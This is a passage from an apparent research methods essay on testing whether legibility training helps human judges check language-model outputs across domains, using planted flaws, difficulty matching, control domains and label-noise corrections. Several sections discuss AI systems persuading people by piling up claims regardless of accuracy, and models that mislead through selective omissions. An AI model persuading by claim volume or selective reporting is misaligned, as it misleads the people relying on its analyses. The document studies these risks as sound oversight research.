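Factual claims and inferences can be scored straight away, but they need separate labels because an inference can be valid even when a figure it relies on is wrong. If extra passengers would require extra buses, the £2 million is too low, but the inference from the two figures that the town could pay is still valid. A judge should therefore not need to know the town's finances to assess the inference.

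Forecasts can be scored once the outcome is known, but this one can be scored only if the town takes the memo's advice. If the town keeps its fares, nobody will find out whether traffic would have fallen. The experimenter could use past decisions instead, as long as the models haven't memorized the outcomes and the judges don't remember them. Even then, a correct forecast is only weak evidence for the argument behind it.

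The value judgement can't be scored. A survey could show how many residents agree with it, but their agreement wouldn't settle what matters more. Even if moral claims can be true or false, as some philosophers hold, the experimenter has no agreed way to find out which are true, and so has no label to score the judgement against.

### Whether legibility needs a settling fact

One view is that legibility has no meaning where no fact settles the question, because a judge who accepts a recommendation there can't be right or wrong, so there is nothing to measure.

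The opposing view is that an analysis is legible if readers can find flaws planted in it and identify the premise they disagree with. A reader who rejects the recommendation may still understand exactly how the author reached it, and that understanding is much of what people want from a policy analysis.

Suppose that Ann and Ben both accept all the memo's facts, but Ann cares more about roads and Ben cares more about travel for poor residents. Ann says the town should not end bus fares, Ben says it should, and neither has made a mistake. If the experimenter labelled the recommendation "correct", Ben would score 100% and Ann 0% only because their priorities differ. The view that there is nothing to measure is therefore right about the recommendation itself.

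Now suppose the experimenter changes the surplus from £3 million to £1 million and leaves the rest of the memo unchanged. The memo's claim that the town could pay £2 million a year without raising taxes no longer follows. Ann and Ben should both reject that claim, whatever they think about roads. Their accuracy is well defined here, and it could vary with how clearly the memo sets out its figures.

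An experiment can also test whether readers can locate a disagreement. In the original memo, Ann can identify the sentence about smoother roads as the one she rejects. In a second version, the experimenter keeps the facts and the recommendation but replaces that sentence with "Free buses are clearly a better use of the money than road repairs." Ann still disagrees, but this version is harder for her to assess because she can't tell whether the author has different priorities or thinks the repairs would achieve little.

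These tests also depend on facts, such as that £1 million doesn't cover £2 million and that one particular sentence conflicts with Ann's priorities. Someone who thinks that legibility requires a fact could therefore say that the tests are consistent with that view. This seems right, but it concedes most of what was in dispute. Legibility does need something for judges to be right about, and a policy analysis contains plenty of it even when its recommendation does not.

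To score the second test, the experimenter has to know where each judge disagrees with the memo. It would be better to assign opinions to judges than to use their own, which they may not know precisely and which the memo may change. Each judge then has to choose the first sentence in the memo that they can no longer accept. For example, judges told to assume that road repairs matter more than easier travel should choose the sentence about smoother roads, and judges told to assume that most new passengers would otherwise have walked should choose the traffic forecast. A judge who guesses would be right about one time in six, compared with one in two for a yes-or-no verdict, so these scores should be reported separately from balanced accuracy.

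Judging only the labelled parts of a policy analysis makes the task easier to check than policy analysis normally is. The experimenter should report what share of each analysis the labels cover, and should keep inferences that take some judgement to assess.

### Why approval and agreement are poor substitutes

Asking readers whether they find an analysis convincing would be much easier, but it might reward skill at persuasion. In the main experiments of *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people rated their agreement with a position on British policy, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system that argued for it, and rated their agreement again. The AI systems shifted opinions by 4.6 points more on a 100-point scale than elite competitive debaters did.

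The AI systems' advantage seems to come largely from the amount of information they provide. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of checkable claims per conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. When the researchers limited an AI system to messages of human length and speed, its claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation, and it was no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching.

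Participants were also bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Participants were just chatting, and a judge with time and instructions to look for errors would probably do better. Still, a measure based on approval would reward a model for adding claims whether or not they were true.

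This is a particular risk for legibility training, because a model that learns to state every assumption will make more explicit claims. Readers might then find its policy analyses more convincing just because they contain more claims. Comparing how often readers accept intact and flawed copies would reveal this. The experimenter should also report the length of each model's analyses and the number of claims in them.

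A measure of agreement among judges doesn't reward acceptance directly, but it can rise as more judges make the same mistake. Suppose 60% of judges accept a flawed memo before training and 90% accept an equally flawed one afterwards. The chance that two judges agree rises from 52% to 82%, while the share who are right falls from 40% to 10%.

Cortes and Lawrence similarly argue that two peer-review committees that chose papers by counting their references would agree perfectly, but their decisions would not be correct. Agreement within a committee doesn't guarantee a correct decision either. In the 2021 experiment, the two committees were each unanimous but reached opposite decisions on 24 papers.

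Gao and Xiao's study shows how agreement can rise without better evidence. Before rerunning the ten published studies, they had 150 AI agents test six hypotheses about a financial market on the same data. Written reviews from other AI agents barely changed the spread of the agents' estimates, but the spread shrank sharply when each agent later saw the five highest-rated reports. Gao and Xiao attribute this largely to imitation. Someone who took agreement as a sign of accuracy would have concluded that the agents had become much more reliable.

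Disagreement between judges is more informative than agreement. High agreement doesn't show that the verdicts are right, but if two judges give opposite verdicts on a question with one answer, at least one is wrong. Low agreement is therefore a good reason to look for an unclear question or a difficult output.

### What planted flaws miss

Planted flaws avoid most of these problems, but they test only the errors that an experimenter thought of and could insert. Changing a figure in the bus memo is easier than planting faults like those the reviewers found in the AI-written papers, such as hand-picked examples or an experiment too small to support its conclusion. Those faults affect the whole design of a study, so planting them convincingly might require running a bad study.

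Omissions are another gap. Suppose two other nearby towns also ended fares and saw no change in traffic. A memo that mentions only the town where traffic fell contains no false statement, and a reader cannot find the problem in the text. AI systems could make such omissions more common. Bertran and colleagues warn that when defensible analyses are easy to produce, it becomes easy to report only the favourable ones. A model could write up an analysis chosen this way with perfect clarity and still mislead its readers.

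The experimenter can test whether judges notice some omissions by giving them a short file of background evidence with each memo. For the flawed copy, the experimenter removes the two unfavourable towns from the memo but leaves them in the file, so judges can find the omission by comparing the memo with the file. The file makes the task longer, and the test still covers only evidence that someone knew to include.

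The intact copies can also be mislabeled. If the experts missed a flaw in the original memo, a judge who finds it and rejects the memo will be marked wrong. Asking judges to identify the faulty sentence would reveal such cases, and a second panel that doesn't know which model wrote the memo could then correct the label. As at the other rungs, the experimenter should report judges' accuracy on the models' natural errors separately.

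## Keeping difficulty and subject matter apart from verifiability

A policy analysis is harder to check than a mathematical proof, but it is also usually longer, calls for different knowledge, and may be harder for a model to get right. Any of these other differences could make the gain from legibility training smaller on policy analysis than on proofs, and the result would look like an effect of verifiability.

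### How difficulty alone can produce a fade

Suppose that legibility training raises judges' balanced accuracy by 10 points on easy tasks and 2 points on hard ones, and that this holds for both code and scientific argument. If 80% of the code tasks are easy but only 20% of the scientific ones are, the measured gains are

$$
\text{code: } 0.8\times 10+0.2\times 2=8.4,\qquad
\text{science: } 0.2\times 10+0.8\times 2=3.6
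$$

The gain seems to fall by more than half, even though the training helps as much with a scientific argument as with a program of the same difficulty.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, derive the general rule. The difference between two models on a benchmark is their difference at each level of difficulty, weighted by how many of the benchmark's questions are at that level. For the ladder,

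$$
\text{gain}_k=\sum_z p_k(z)\,\Delta(z)
$$

where $\Delta(z)$ is the gain on tasks of difficulty $z$ and $p_k(z)$ is the share of rung $k$'s tasks that have that difficulty. They also prove a limit on how much the mix can distort a comparison. The limit is the steepest rate at which the gain changes with difficulty, multiplied by the average distance that tasks would have to move along the difficulty scale to turn one mix into the other. In the example, the gain changes by 8 points between easy and hard, and 60% of the tasks would have to move the whole way. The limit is therefore 4.8 points, which is exactly the difference between 8.4 and 3.6.

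Existing test sets have very different mixes of easy and hard questions. Sun and colleagues estimated the difficulty of every question in 25 benchmarks and compared each benchmark with an even spread from its easiest question to its hardest. In ten of them, questions would have to move by an average of at least 10% of the difficulty range to become evenly spread. Eight had a gap with no questions that covered at least 10% of the range. If legibility training helped only with tasks in that gap, the benchmark could show no improvement.

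The mix of easy and hard tasks can also hide a real decline in gains from one domain to another. Suppose legibility training improves code by 10 points on easy tasks and 2 on hard ones, and improves scientific argument by half as much, 5 points and 1. If 20% of the code tasks and 80% of the scientific tasks are easy, the average gain is 3.6 points for code and 4.2 for science. Gains may also be larger on hard tasks than on easy ones. Kirchner and colleagues found that correctness-only training harmed legibility most on problems the model could not reliably solve, so legibility training may have more damage to prevent on hard tasks.

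The remedy is to calculate the gain separately at each level of difficulty, then average the levels using the same weights for every rung. With equal weights, the gain in the first example is 6 points for both code and science, and in the second it is 6 points for code and 3 for science. Balanced accuracy also needs to be calculated within each level before averaging. Models answer easy tasks correctly more often than hard ones, so pooling all the outputs would mostly test whether judges accept correct answers to easy tasks and reject incorrect answers to hard ones.

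### Producing an answer and checking one

Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 is right. The task has high production difficulty (it is hard to produce a correct output) and low checking difficulty (it is easy to tell whether an output is correct). Wei's diet of bison and broccoli is the reverse, because it is quick to propose but slow to test.

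The experimenter should match the rungs on how hard it is to produce an answer, because the ladder is not meant to test whether the gain shrinks on harder tasks. How hard it is to check an answer needs different treatment, because that is partly what verifiability means.

Suppose the gain is 8 points on outputs that are easy to check and 2 on outputs that are hard to check. If 90% of proofs but only 20% of policy analyses are easy to check, the average gains are 7.4 and 3.2 points. This drop is a real effect of the lower verifiability of policy analysis. If the experimenter gave both domains the same share of easy-to-check outputs, the gains would be equal. The arithmetic is the same as in the example of code and science, but here the adjustment removes the effect under study. In practice, such matching would keep a policy memo's budget sums and discard its forecasts, leaving little that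 counts as policy analysis.

An output can be hard to check for reasons that have little to do with verifiability, such as its length or a judge's unfamiliarity with the vocabulary. The experimenter can control these factors separately.

The difficulty of producing an answer is also linked to the difficulty of checking it, because judges often check an answer by solving the problem themselves. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 language models answer 4,444 questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and then judge one another's answers without seeing the answer key. They measured a question's difficulty by how often the models got it right. As questions became easier, the judges accepted more of the correct answers but did not consistently reject more of the incorrect ones. Judges rejected correct answers to hard questions partly because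 they often got the answer wrong themselves and then rejected answers that disagreed with theirs. On hard questions, 39.1% of the rejections of correct answers contained such a mistake.

Matching rungs on production difficulty will therefore also remove some of the difference in checking difficulty. If the fade still appears despite this smaller difference, it is more convincing, though it may understate the full effect of verifiability.

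Zhou and colleagues also found that stronger models make errors that are harder to catch. In mathematics, one judge rejected 68% of the incorrect solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models tended to contradict themselves, while strong ones carried an early mistake consistently to the end.

The correctness-only model is usually more accurate than the legibility-trained model, so judges could do better on the legibility-trained model's outputs simply because its mistakes are more obvious. To reduce this problem, the experimenter can compare judges only on tasks that every model got right at least once and wrong at least once, much as Zhou and colleagues did, and use planted errors to control for the remaining differences in how subtle the mistakes are.

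### Matching by success rate or completion time

The most direct measure of production difficulty is the starting model's success rate, the share of its attempts at a task that are correct. The experimenter should use the starting model because training changes the success rates of the other two. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) uses a related measure, the share of a group of models that fail a question, and notes that the result depends on which models are in the group. The experimenter could repeat the matching with success rates from a second model to see whether the conclusion changes.

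Success rates need reference labels, which are scarce and noisy on the lower rungs. Suppose labels are wrong at a rate $e$, whether or not the output is correct. If the model's true success rate on a task is $s$, its measured success rate is

$$
m=s(1-e)+(1-s)e
$$

With 30% label noise, a true success rate of 90% appears as 66% and a true rate of 10% appears as 34%, so every task looks moderately difficult. The experimenter might then match a scientific task that the model nearly always gets right with a programming task that it fails a third of the time. If the noise rate $e$ is known, the experimenter can calculate the true rate from the measured rate $m$ as $(m-e)/(1-2e)$, but this correction becomes unreliable as $e$ approaches 50%.

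Labels are also expensive. Estimating success rates for 100 policy tasks from eight attempts each takes 800 expert verdicts, which would cost $160,000 at a hypothetical $200 each. Eight attempts still give only a rough estimate. If a task's true success rate is 50%, the measured rate will be 25% or lower about one time in seven.

Asking a language model to rate the difficulty would take fewer resources, but the ratings may be unreliable. In *Toward Trustworthy Difficulty Assessments* (2025), GPT-4o rated programming problems as easy, medium or hard. It did much worse than a simpler statistical model and often rated hard problems as easy. Difficulty can also be estimated from a model's internal representation of the question, and *The LLM Already Knows* (2025) reports accurate estimates on six datasets. This method doesn't need a label for the question being rated, but without labels nobody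 can confirm that the estimates remain accurate for policy analysis.

Human completion time avoids some of these problems. The experimenter records how many hours specialists take to produce an acceptable answer, and the unit is the same in every domain. But time measures the amount of work as well as its difficulty. A clerk copying figures from 100 town budgets and a mathematician finding a proof might both need three hours.

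Tasks that people find hard may be easy for a model, and vice versa. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) compared difficulty for thousands of language models with human measures such as school grade, expert ratings and the number of reasoning steps, and found mostly weak correlations. One of the hardest science questions for the models, written for eight- or nine-year-olds, was about what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving. Completion time might track model difficulty better, but the study did not measure it, so we shouldn't assume that it does.

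### Item response theory and the missing link

*Item response theory* (IRT) was developed for educational tests. It estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of the people or models answering them from the same set of results. In its simplest form, also called the Rasch model,

$$
P(Y_{ij}=1)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_j-b_i)}}
$$

Here $Y_{ij}$ is 1 if model $j$ answers question $i$ correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and $P(Y_{ij}=1)$ is the probability of a correct answer. The ability of model $j$ is $\theta_j$, the difficulty of question $i$ is $b_i$, and $e$ is the constant 2.718... A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The chance rises to 73% if its ability is one unit higher and falls to 27% if it is one unit lower.

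Sun and colleagues prefer the Rasch model to counting failures because it accounts for how capable the failing models are. But the two methods rank the questions in the same order if every model attempts every question equally often. The Rasch model is most useful when different models have attempted different questions, because a failure on a question that only strong models attempted is stronger evidence that the question is hard.

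IRT can't by itself show whether a programming task is as difficult as a policy task. The formula depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding 3 to every ability and every difficulty changes none of the probabilities. Each separate analysis therefore has an arbitrary zero point, and a difficulty of 1 on a code test need not equal a difficulty of 1 on a policy test. Dividing each test into ten levels doesn't help, because the hardest tenth of an easy test may be easier than the easiest tenth of a hard one.

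To put two tests on one scale, researchers need a link between them, such as shared questions or test-takers. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) uses language models as the shared test-takers, which works well because the same models can answer every question. It links parts of the same benchmark, where it is reasonable to assume that a model's ability stays the same.

That assumption is doubtful across domains. Suppose a model solves half the code tasks and half the policy tasks. We can't tell from these results whether the two sets are equally difficult, or whether the policy tasks are easier and the model is worse at policy. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) describes the same problem with translated tests, where the language affects how well models perform, so researchers have no clear way to match models by ability.

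The starting model's success rate is probably the best basis for matching tasks across the ladder. Tasks with equal success rates are equally hard *for that model*. Matching on this rate rules out the explanation that tasks on the lower rungs were too hard for the model, but it doesn't show that the tasks are equally hard in general. In policy analysis, the experimenter can match only the parts that have labels, such as inferences and factual claims.

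IRT could also measure checking difficulty. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) treats graders as the test-takers and the answers they grade as the questions, so an answer's difficulty is how hard it is to grade correctly. Applied to the ladder, this method would separately measure how hard each rung's outputs are to check. The experimenter should report this measure but not use it for matching.

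### Training on easy tasks and testing on hard ones

Even with matched rungs, the test tasks could all be much harder than the grade-school problems used for training. Researchers disagree about how well training carries over from easy tasks to hard ones.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, reached the optimistic conclusion. They gave language models from that period easy or hard examples, either in the prompt or as training data, and then tested them on hard questions. The questions covered school and college science, general knowledge and grade-school mathematics, and the researchers measured difficulty mainly in human terms. They calculated how much of the benefit of hard examples the easy ones provided:

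$$
\text{supervision gap recovered}=\frac{\text{Easy}-\text{Unsupervised}}{\text{Hard}-\text{Unsupervised}}
$$

Each term is the model's accuracy on the hard questions after it is given easy examples, hard examples or no examples. The measure has the same form as retention, with difficulty in place of domain, and was usually between 70% and 100%. With college-level test questions and examples in the prompt, it was 74% for eighth-grade examples (ages 13 to 14) and 57% for third-grade examples (ages 8 to 9).

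Hase and colleagues suggest that the examples bring out knowledge the model already has rather than teaching it new skills. If legibility training works the same way, a few easy problems might be enough to bring out clear writing on much harder tasks. But Hase and colleagues measured whether answers were correct, not whether a judge could check them.

Kordi and colleagues later found much weaker generalisation. They used IRT to estimate question difficulty in six datasets, from the results of more than 4,000 models on each. They divided each dataset into ten levels, trained models with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters on one level at a time, and tested them on the other nine. Training helped most at neighbouring levels and less at more distant ones, where accuracy sometimes fell below that of the untrained model. This happened whether the training questions were easier or harder than the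 test questions.

The studies differ in several ways that could explain the disagreement. Kordi and colleagues point out that their ten levels allow much larger differences in difficulty, and that questions people consider hard may include many that models answer easily. Unlike Hase and colleagues, they report only the improvement over the untrained model, not the improvement from training at the test level itself. On one set of school science questions, training at any level brought almost no improvement at the others. That might mean that the benefit didn't carry over, or that there was little benefit to carry over.

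They also trained models to imitate given answers. Legibility training uses reinforcement learning, which did less damage outside the training domain than imitation did in the study by Huan and colleagues. So the results are a reason not to assume that a legibility gain would stay the same as difficulty increases, but they don't show that it would shrink.

The experimenter can test the effect of difficulty within mathematics before trying any other domain. Judges would assess the trained models' solutions to problems with known answers, from grade-school arithmetic to competition problems. If the gain from legibility training fell from 10 points to 2 as the problems got harder, a similar fall between mathematics and science would be weak evidence that lower verifiability reduces the gain.

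A third study looks at what else can change between easy, labelled tasks and hard, unlabelled ones. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a project supported by Anthropic, tested ways of getting a language model to tell true statements from false ones without labels for that task. Some methods used no labels. Another trained on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, in the hope that the training would carry over to harder questions.

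The researchers gave the model a correct and an incorrect solution to each grade-school problem and asked which was better. When the prompt also said that a professor favoured one answer, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Adding exclamation marks and other punctuation to one solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points. On real political statements, nearly every method tracked whether the statement was left-wing or right-wing more closely than whether it was true, even though the prompt asked about truth.

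In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method would give the opinions intermediate scores, but the methods they tested were about as confident about the opinions as about the mathematics. One method classed all the typically liberal opinions as correct, according to a summary on Anthropic's website.

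Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that mixing mathematics with political opinions is unrealistic, and that some methods simply learned to tell the two datasets apart. They studied how models recognise truth, not how models write, so their results apply mainly to small models used as judges. A small judge could do well on mathematics and then score policy analyses by their political leaning. To detect this, the experimenter should keep the recommendation the same in the intact and flawed copies of each memo. A judge that responds only to political leaning would then have a balanced accuracy of 50%.

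### Length, format, judges and pretraining

Longer outputs can shrink the benefit of legibility training when judges have a fixed amount of time. Suppose a judge can check ten steps, and each incorrect output has one wrong step, which is equally likely to be at any position. If the judge reaches that step, legibility training raises the chance of spotting the error from 60% to 80%. The share of incorrect outputs the judge rejects then rises by 20 points for ten-step outputs, but by only 5 points for forty-step outputs, because the judge reaches the wrong step in only a quarter of them. If the judge accepts correct outputs as often as before, balanced accuracy rises by 10 points for ten-step outputs and 2.5 points for forty-step outputs.

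The experimenter can give judges more time for longer outputs, or choose tasks for which the starting model's outputs have similar lengths. The experimenter shouldn't trim the trained models' outputs to equal length, because legibility training may help partly by making them shorter. Similar length doesn't guarantee similar difficulty. Kordi and colleagues found that in a set of competition mathematics problems, questions with longer answers tended to be harder for models (a correlation of 0.56), but in a broad test of academic subjects they tended to be slightly easier (−0.28).

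Format can matter even within one subject. When Kordi and colleagues trained models on the solutions supplied with the competition problems, every model got worse, so they switched to correct solutions in the models' own style. Proofs, programs and memos on the ladder will inevitably look different, but the judges' task can stay much the same. Each output can begin with the claim it is meant to establish, and judges can always give a yes-or-no verdict and a confidence level.

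Judges' expertise is harder to equalise. If the same contractors judge every rung, they may know too little economics to benefit from clearer policy analyses. If specialists judge each rung, the mathematicians and economists may differ in patience, pay or strictness. The experimenter should use two groups at every rung, one with training in the subject and one without. If economists gained 6 points on the policy analyses and other judges gained 1, this would suggest that the analyses had become easier to check, but only for people with training in economics.

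Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that expertise will matter most on questions of medium difficulty. On these, models that were better at answering the questions were also much better at judging answers (a correlation above 0.9). On hard questions, greater ability helped little, and in mathematics balanced accuracy levelled off at about 65%. If people are similar, recruiting better judges may not restore the gain on very hard tasks.

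Finally, the domains differ in how much of their material a model is likely to have seen in pretraining. Hase et al. and Kordi et al. both acknowledge that their models may have seen the test questions before. Standard theorems and programming exercises appear widely online, often with clear explanations, while a memo about bus fares in an invented town does not. A model that remembers a solution will have a high success rate, so a hard task will look easy. It may also reproduce a clear human explanation even without legibility training, which leaves that training little to improve. A small model acting as judge may remember the answer too.

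Private tasks written after all the models' training data was collected would prevent the models from recalling particular answers. The models would still have an advantage on proofs, because they have read more good proofs than good policy memos. The starting model has the same advantage, so comparing the trained models with it at each rung accounts for part of the difference.

### Two control domains

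Matching can't separate verifiability from distance from mathematics, because the two go together on the ladder. Proofs are mathematical and fairly easy to check, while policy analysis is neither. Hiding tests from judges changes how checkable a program is without changing its subject, but it leaves out the effect of moving further from mathematics. Yin and colleagues solved a similar problem by varying training prompts and rewards separately. Two extra domains would make the same kind of comparison possible here:

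| | Easier to check | Harder to check |
|---|---|---|
| Close to mathematics | Natural-language proofs | Choosing a mathematical model for a real situation |
| Far from mathematics | Factual questions with answer keys | Policy analysis |

Choosing a mathematical model is close to the training problems, but the choice is hard to check. Suppose a lake contains 1,000 fish, and fish with plenty of space increase by 20% a year. If nothing limits the population, there will be about 6,190 fish after ten years. If the lake can support only 3,000, a standard model in which growth slows as the lake fills predicts about 2,270. Both calculations are correct, but choosing between them requires knowing about the food supply, predators and disease. An ecologist could give an opinion, but a reliable answer might take years of counting.

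For reference labels, the experimenter could use past cases in which biologists later counted the fish, together with a panel's verdict on whether the choice of model was reasonable given what was known. When the planted flaw is an unlimited-growth model, the evidence against it should require interpretation, as several years of incomplete catch records would. If the background material stated that the lake supports 3,000 fish, a judge could refute the model at a glance, and the task would no longer be hard to check.

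Factual questions with answer keys are far from mathematics but easy to check. For example, a model might be asked whether the Suez Canal or the first railway across the United States opened first. Both opened in 1869, so the judge needs an answer that gives the months, May for the railway and November for the canal, and can then check each date. Judges may not know the facts, so they need reference pages. They shouldn't have the answer key, because, like Lean on the formal rung, it would leave no room for a gain from legibility training.

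If the experimenter matches all four domains on the starting model's success rate, their gains might follow any of these patterns, with invented figures in points:

| What reduces the gain | Proofs | Choosing a model | Factual questions | Policy analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low verifiability only | 8 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Distance from mathematics only | 8 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Each removes part of it | 8 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
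| Only the combination | 8 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Either one is enough | 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Proofs and policy analysis have the same gains in every row, so the original ladder couldn't tell these explanations apart.

If only verifiability matters, training on more subjects would probably help little, and it would be better to give judges more evidence or better tools. In that case, the gain on code should also fall when the experimenter hides the tests. If it doesn't, the low gain on choosing a model may be due to something else about that task, such as the knowledge it requires.

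If only distance from mathematics matters, the model may have learned the layout of mathematical solutions, which suits a calculation about fish but not a question about canals. Training on a wider range of subjects would then be the obvious next step. A 2-point gain on factual questions could also mean that clearer writing does little to help anyone check facts. Because these questions have answer keys, the experimenter can give another model legibility training on them and calculate retention. If that model also gains about 2 points, distance from mathematics does not explain the small gain.

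Averages can't distinguish the other three patterns. With $G$ for the gain in each domain, the average effects are

$$
\text{verifiability}=\frac{(G_{\text{proofs}}-G_{\text{choosing}})+(G_{\text{facts}}-G_{\text{policy}})}{2}
$$

$$
\text{distance}=\frac{(G_{\text{proofs}}-G_{\text{facts}})+(G_{\text{choosing}}-G_{\text{policy}})}{2}
$$

Both effects are 3 points in each of the last three rows, although the rows have different practical implications. If only the combination does harm, legibility training on mathematics would be useful for most tasks outside areas like policy analysis. If either one is enough, it would be useful for little besides mathematics that is easy to check. The interaction tells them apart:

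$$
\text{interaction}=G_{\text{proofs}}-G_{\text{choosing}}-G_{\text{facts}}+G_{\text{policy}}
$$

It is 0 when each removes part of the gain, −6 when only the combination does harm, and 6 when either one is enough.

The interaction is harder to measure precisely than the average effects. If the gains are estimated independently, each with a standard error of 1.5 points, then each average effect also has a standard error of 1.5 points, but the interaction has a standard error of 3. An interaction of 6 points would then be only two standard errors from zero, and halving its standard error would take about four times as many judgements.

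If each cell of the design has only one domain, a peculiarity of that domain could also be mistaken for an effect of verifiability or distance from mathematics. Factual answers, for example, are short, and models may have memorised them. A second domain in each control cell would help. Rough numerical estimates, such as how many piano tuners work in a city, are also close to mathematics and often hard to check, while questions about what a written contract says are far from mathematics and fairly easy to check. If the two domains in a cell gave very different gains, it would be wrong to attribute either result to verifiability or distance alone.

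## Finding where the gains fade

Once the domains are ordered by verifiability and the tasks match in difficulty, an experimenter can measure the gain from mathematical training in each domain. Finding where that gain fades also requires a definition of "fade", and three reasonable definitions can each give a different answer.

### Three definitions that can disagree

These invented gains, in points of balanced accuracy, compare legibility-trained models with the correctness-only model:

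| Rung | Gain from training on mathematics | Gain from training in the domain | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 12 | 12 | 100% |
| Natural-language proofs | 9 | 10 | 90% |
| Code with partial tests | 7 | 10 | 70% |
| Scientific argument | 3 | 6 | 50% |
| Policy analysis | 1 | 2 | 50% |

New mathematics problems are the reference point. The two kinds of training are the same there, so retention is 100% by definition. The table omits formal proofs because there is no room for a gain when judges can run Lean, and the zero would look like a collapse in the most verifiable domain.

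The gain might be said to fade at the first rung where it is no longer *detectable*, meaning that the experimenter can't distinguish it from zero. Which rung that is depends on the budget for judgements. With 1,250 independent judgements of each model's outputs at each rung, the experimenter would usually detect the 7-point gain on code but miss the 3-point gain on scientific argument. With about 3,500, the first undetectable gain would be on policy analysis, and with about 33,000, the gain would be detectable at every rung.

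Choosing a minimum size for the gain avoids this problem. If a gain of less than 5 points is too small to matter, the gain fades at scientific argument, and more judgements only make that clearer. The result is different with a minimum retention. If training on mathematics must provide at least 75% of the benefit of training in the domain itself, it already falls short on code.

The size of the gain matters most for deciding whether to rely on the mathematics-trained model, while retention matters more for deciding whether to collect labels in a new domain. Detectability doesn't settle either decision, though people would probably use it by default to define where the gains fade.

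The fall from the 12 points in mathematics has two parts:

$$
12-\text{gain}_k=(12-\text{in-domain gain}_k)+(\text{in-domain gain}_k-\text{gain}_k)
$$

In policy analysis, the least verifiable domain, the gain falls by 11 points. Of these, 10 reflect how little any legibility training achieves there, so training on policy analyses would recover only 1. In code, the gain falls by 5 points, 3 of them from incomplete transfer and 2 from the limits of legibility training itself.

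### How wrong labels shrink the gain

Reference labels tend to get worse as domains become less verifiable, and this alone can make a constant gain seem to fade. Suppose half of the outputs are truly correct, and labels are wrong at rate $e$, equally often for correct and incorrect outputs and independently of the judges' verdicts. If judges accept a share $a$ of the correct outputs and a share $f$ of the incorrect ones, their true balanced accuracy is $\tfrac12+\tfrac12(a-f)$.

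The outputs labelled correct are a mixture, and judges accept $(1-e)a+ef$ of them. They accept $ea+(1-e)f$ of the outputs labelled incorrect. The difference between these shares is $(1-2e)(a-f)$, so

$$
\text{measured balanced accuracy}=\tfrac12+\tfrac12(1-2e)(a-f)
$$

Subtracting one model's figure from another's removes the first ½, which leaves

$$
\text{measured gain}=(1-2e)\times\text{true gain}
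$$

At $e=0.25$, a true gain of 12 points appears as 6. *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (2015) uses the same factor to describe how random label errors pull probabilities towards one half. If the true gain were 10 points at every rung and the label noise rates were 0%, 5%, 10%, 13% and 30%, the measured gains would be 10, 9, 8, 7.4 and 4 points.

The experimenter can divide a measured gain by $1-2e$ to recover its true size, but this also magnifies the random error. At $e=0.25$ the variance quadruples. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) simulated a similar correction for estimates of a model's accuracy. When the judge was right only 60% of the time, the corrected intervals were roughly ten times as wide as those from two alternative methods.

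The factor is $1-2e$ only when half of the outputs are truly correct. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) gives a more general rule by treating each labelled group as a mixture of correct and incorrect cases. Under this rule, the factor is the share of truly correct outputs among those labelled correct, minus the share among those labelled incorrect.

This can create an apparent gain where there is none. Suppose that 80% of the correctness-only model's outputs and 60% of the legibility-trained model's are correct, roughly their accuracies on the grade-school problems. If judges' true balanced accuracy is 70% for both models and a quarter of the labels are wrong, the measured balanced accuracies are 57.0% and 59.7%, a gain of 2.7 points that comes entirely from the label errors. Showing judges equal numbers of outputs labelled correct and incorrect doesn't help,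 because some of the labels are wrong. Using pairs of intact and flawed copies mostly solves the problem, since each model then supplies the same number of each.

Labels can also be worse for one model's outputs than for another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had language models grade two other models' answers to biology questions. The graders distinguished right from wrong answers much better for one model than for the other. A correction that assumed equal error rates then ranked the less accurate model higher, with high confidence. The experimenter should therefore estimate label noise separately for each model.

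### What retention cancels

If the label noise is the same for all the models at a rung, it doesn't change retention, because it shrinks the gains in the numerator and denominator by the same factor. With a quarter of the labels wrong, the gains on code would appear as 3.5 and 5 points instead of 7 and 10, and retention would still be 70%.

The estimate becomes much less precise, however. If $s_L$, $s_{L_k}$ and $s_C$ are the standard errors of the balanced accuracies for the mathematics-trained, domain-trained and correctness-only models, $D$ is the in-domain gain and $R$ is retention, then approximately

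$$
\text{standard error of }R=\frac{\sqrt{s_L^2+R^2s_{L_k}^2+(1-R)^2s_C^2}}{D}
$$

Suppose judges' true balanced accuracies on code are 72%, 75% and 65%, in the same order, with 1,250 independent judgements of each model. The 95% interval for retention runs from 39% to 101% with perfect labels, but if a quarter of the labels are wrong, it widens to between 2% and 138% and excludes almost no plausible value.

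This formula works badly when the in-domain gain is close to zero. The experimenter can instead use bootstrapping, which draws many new samples from the data and recalculates retention each time. If the in-domain gain is near or below zero in many of these samples, reporting the two gains separately is better than reporting their ratio.

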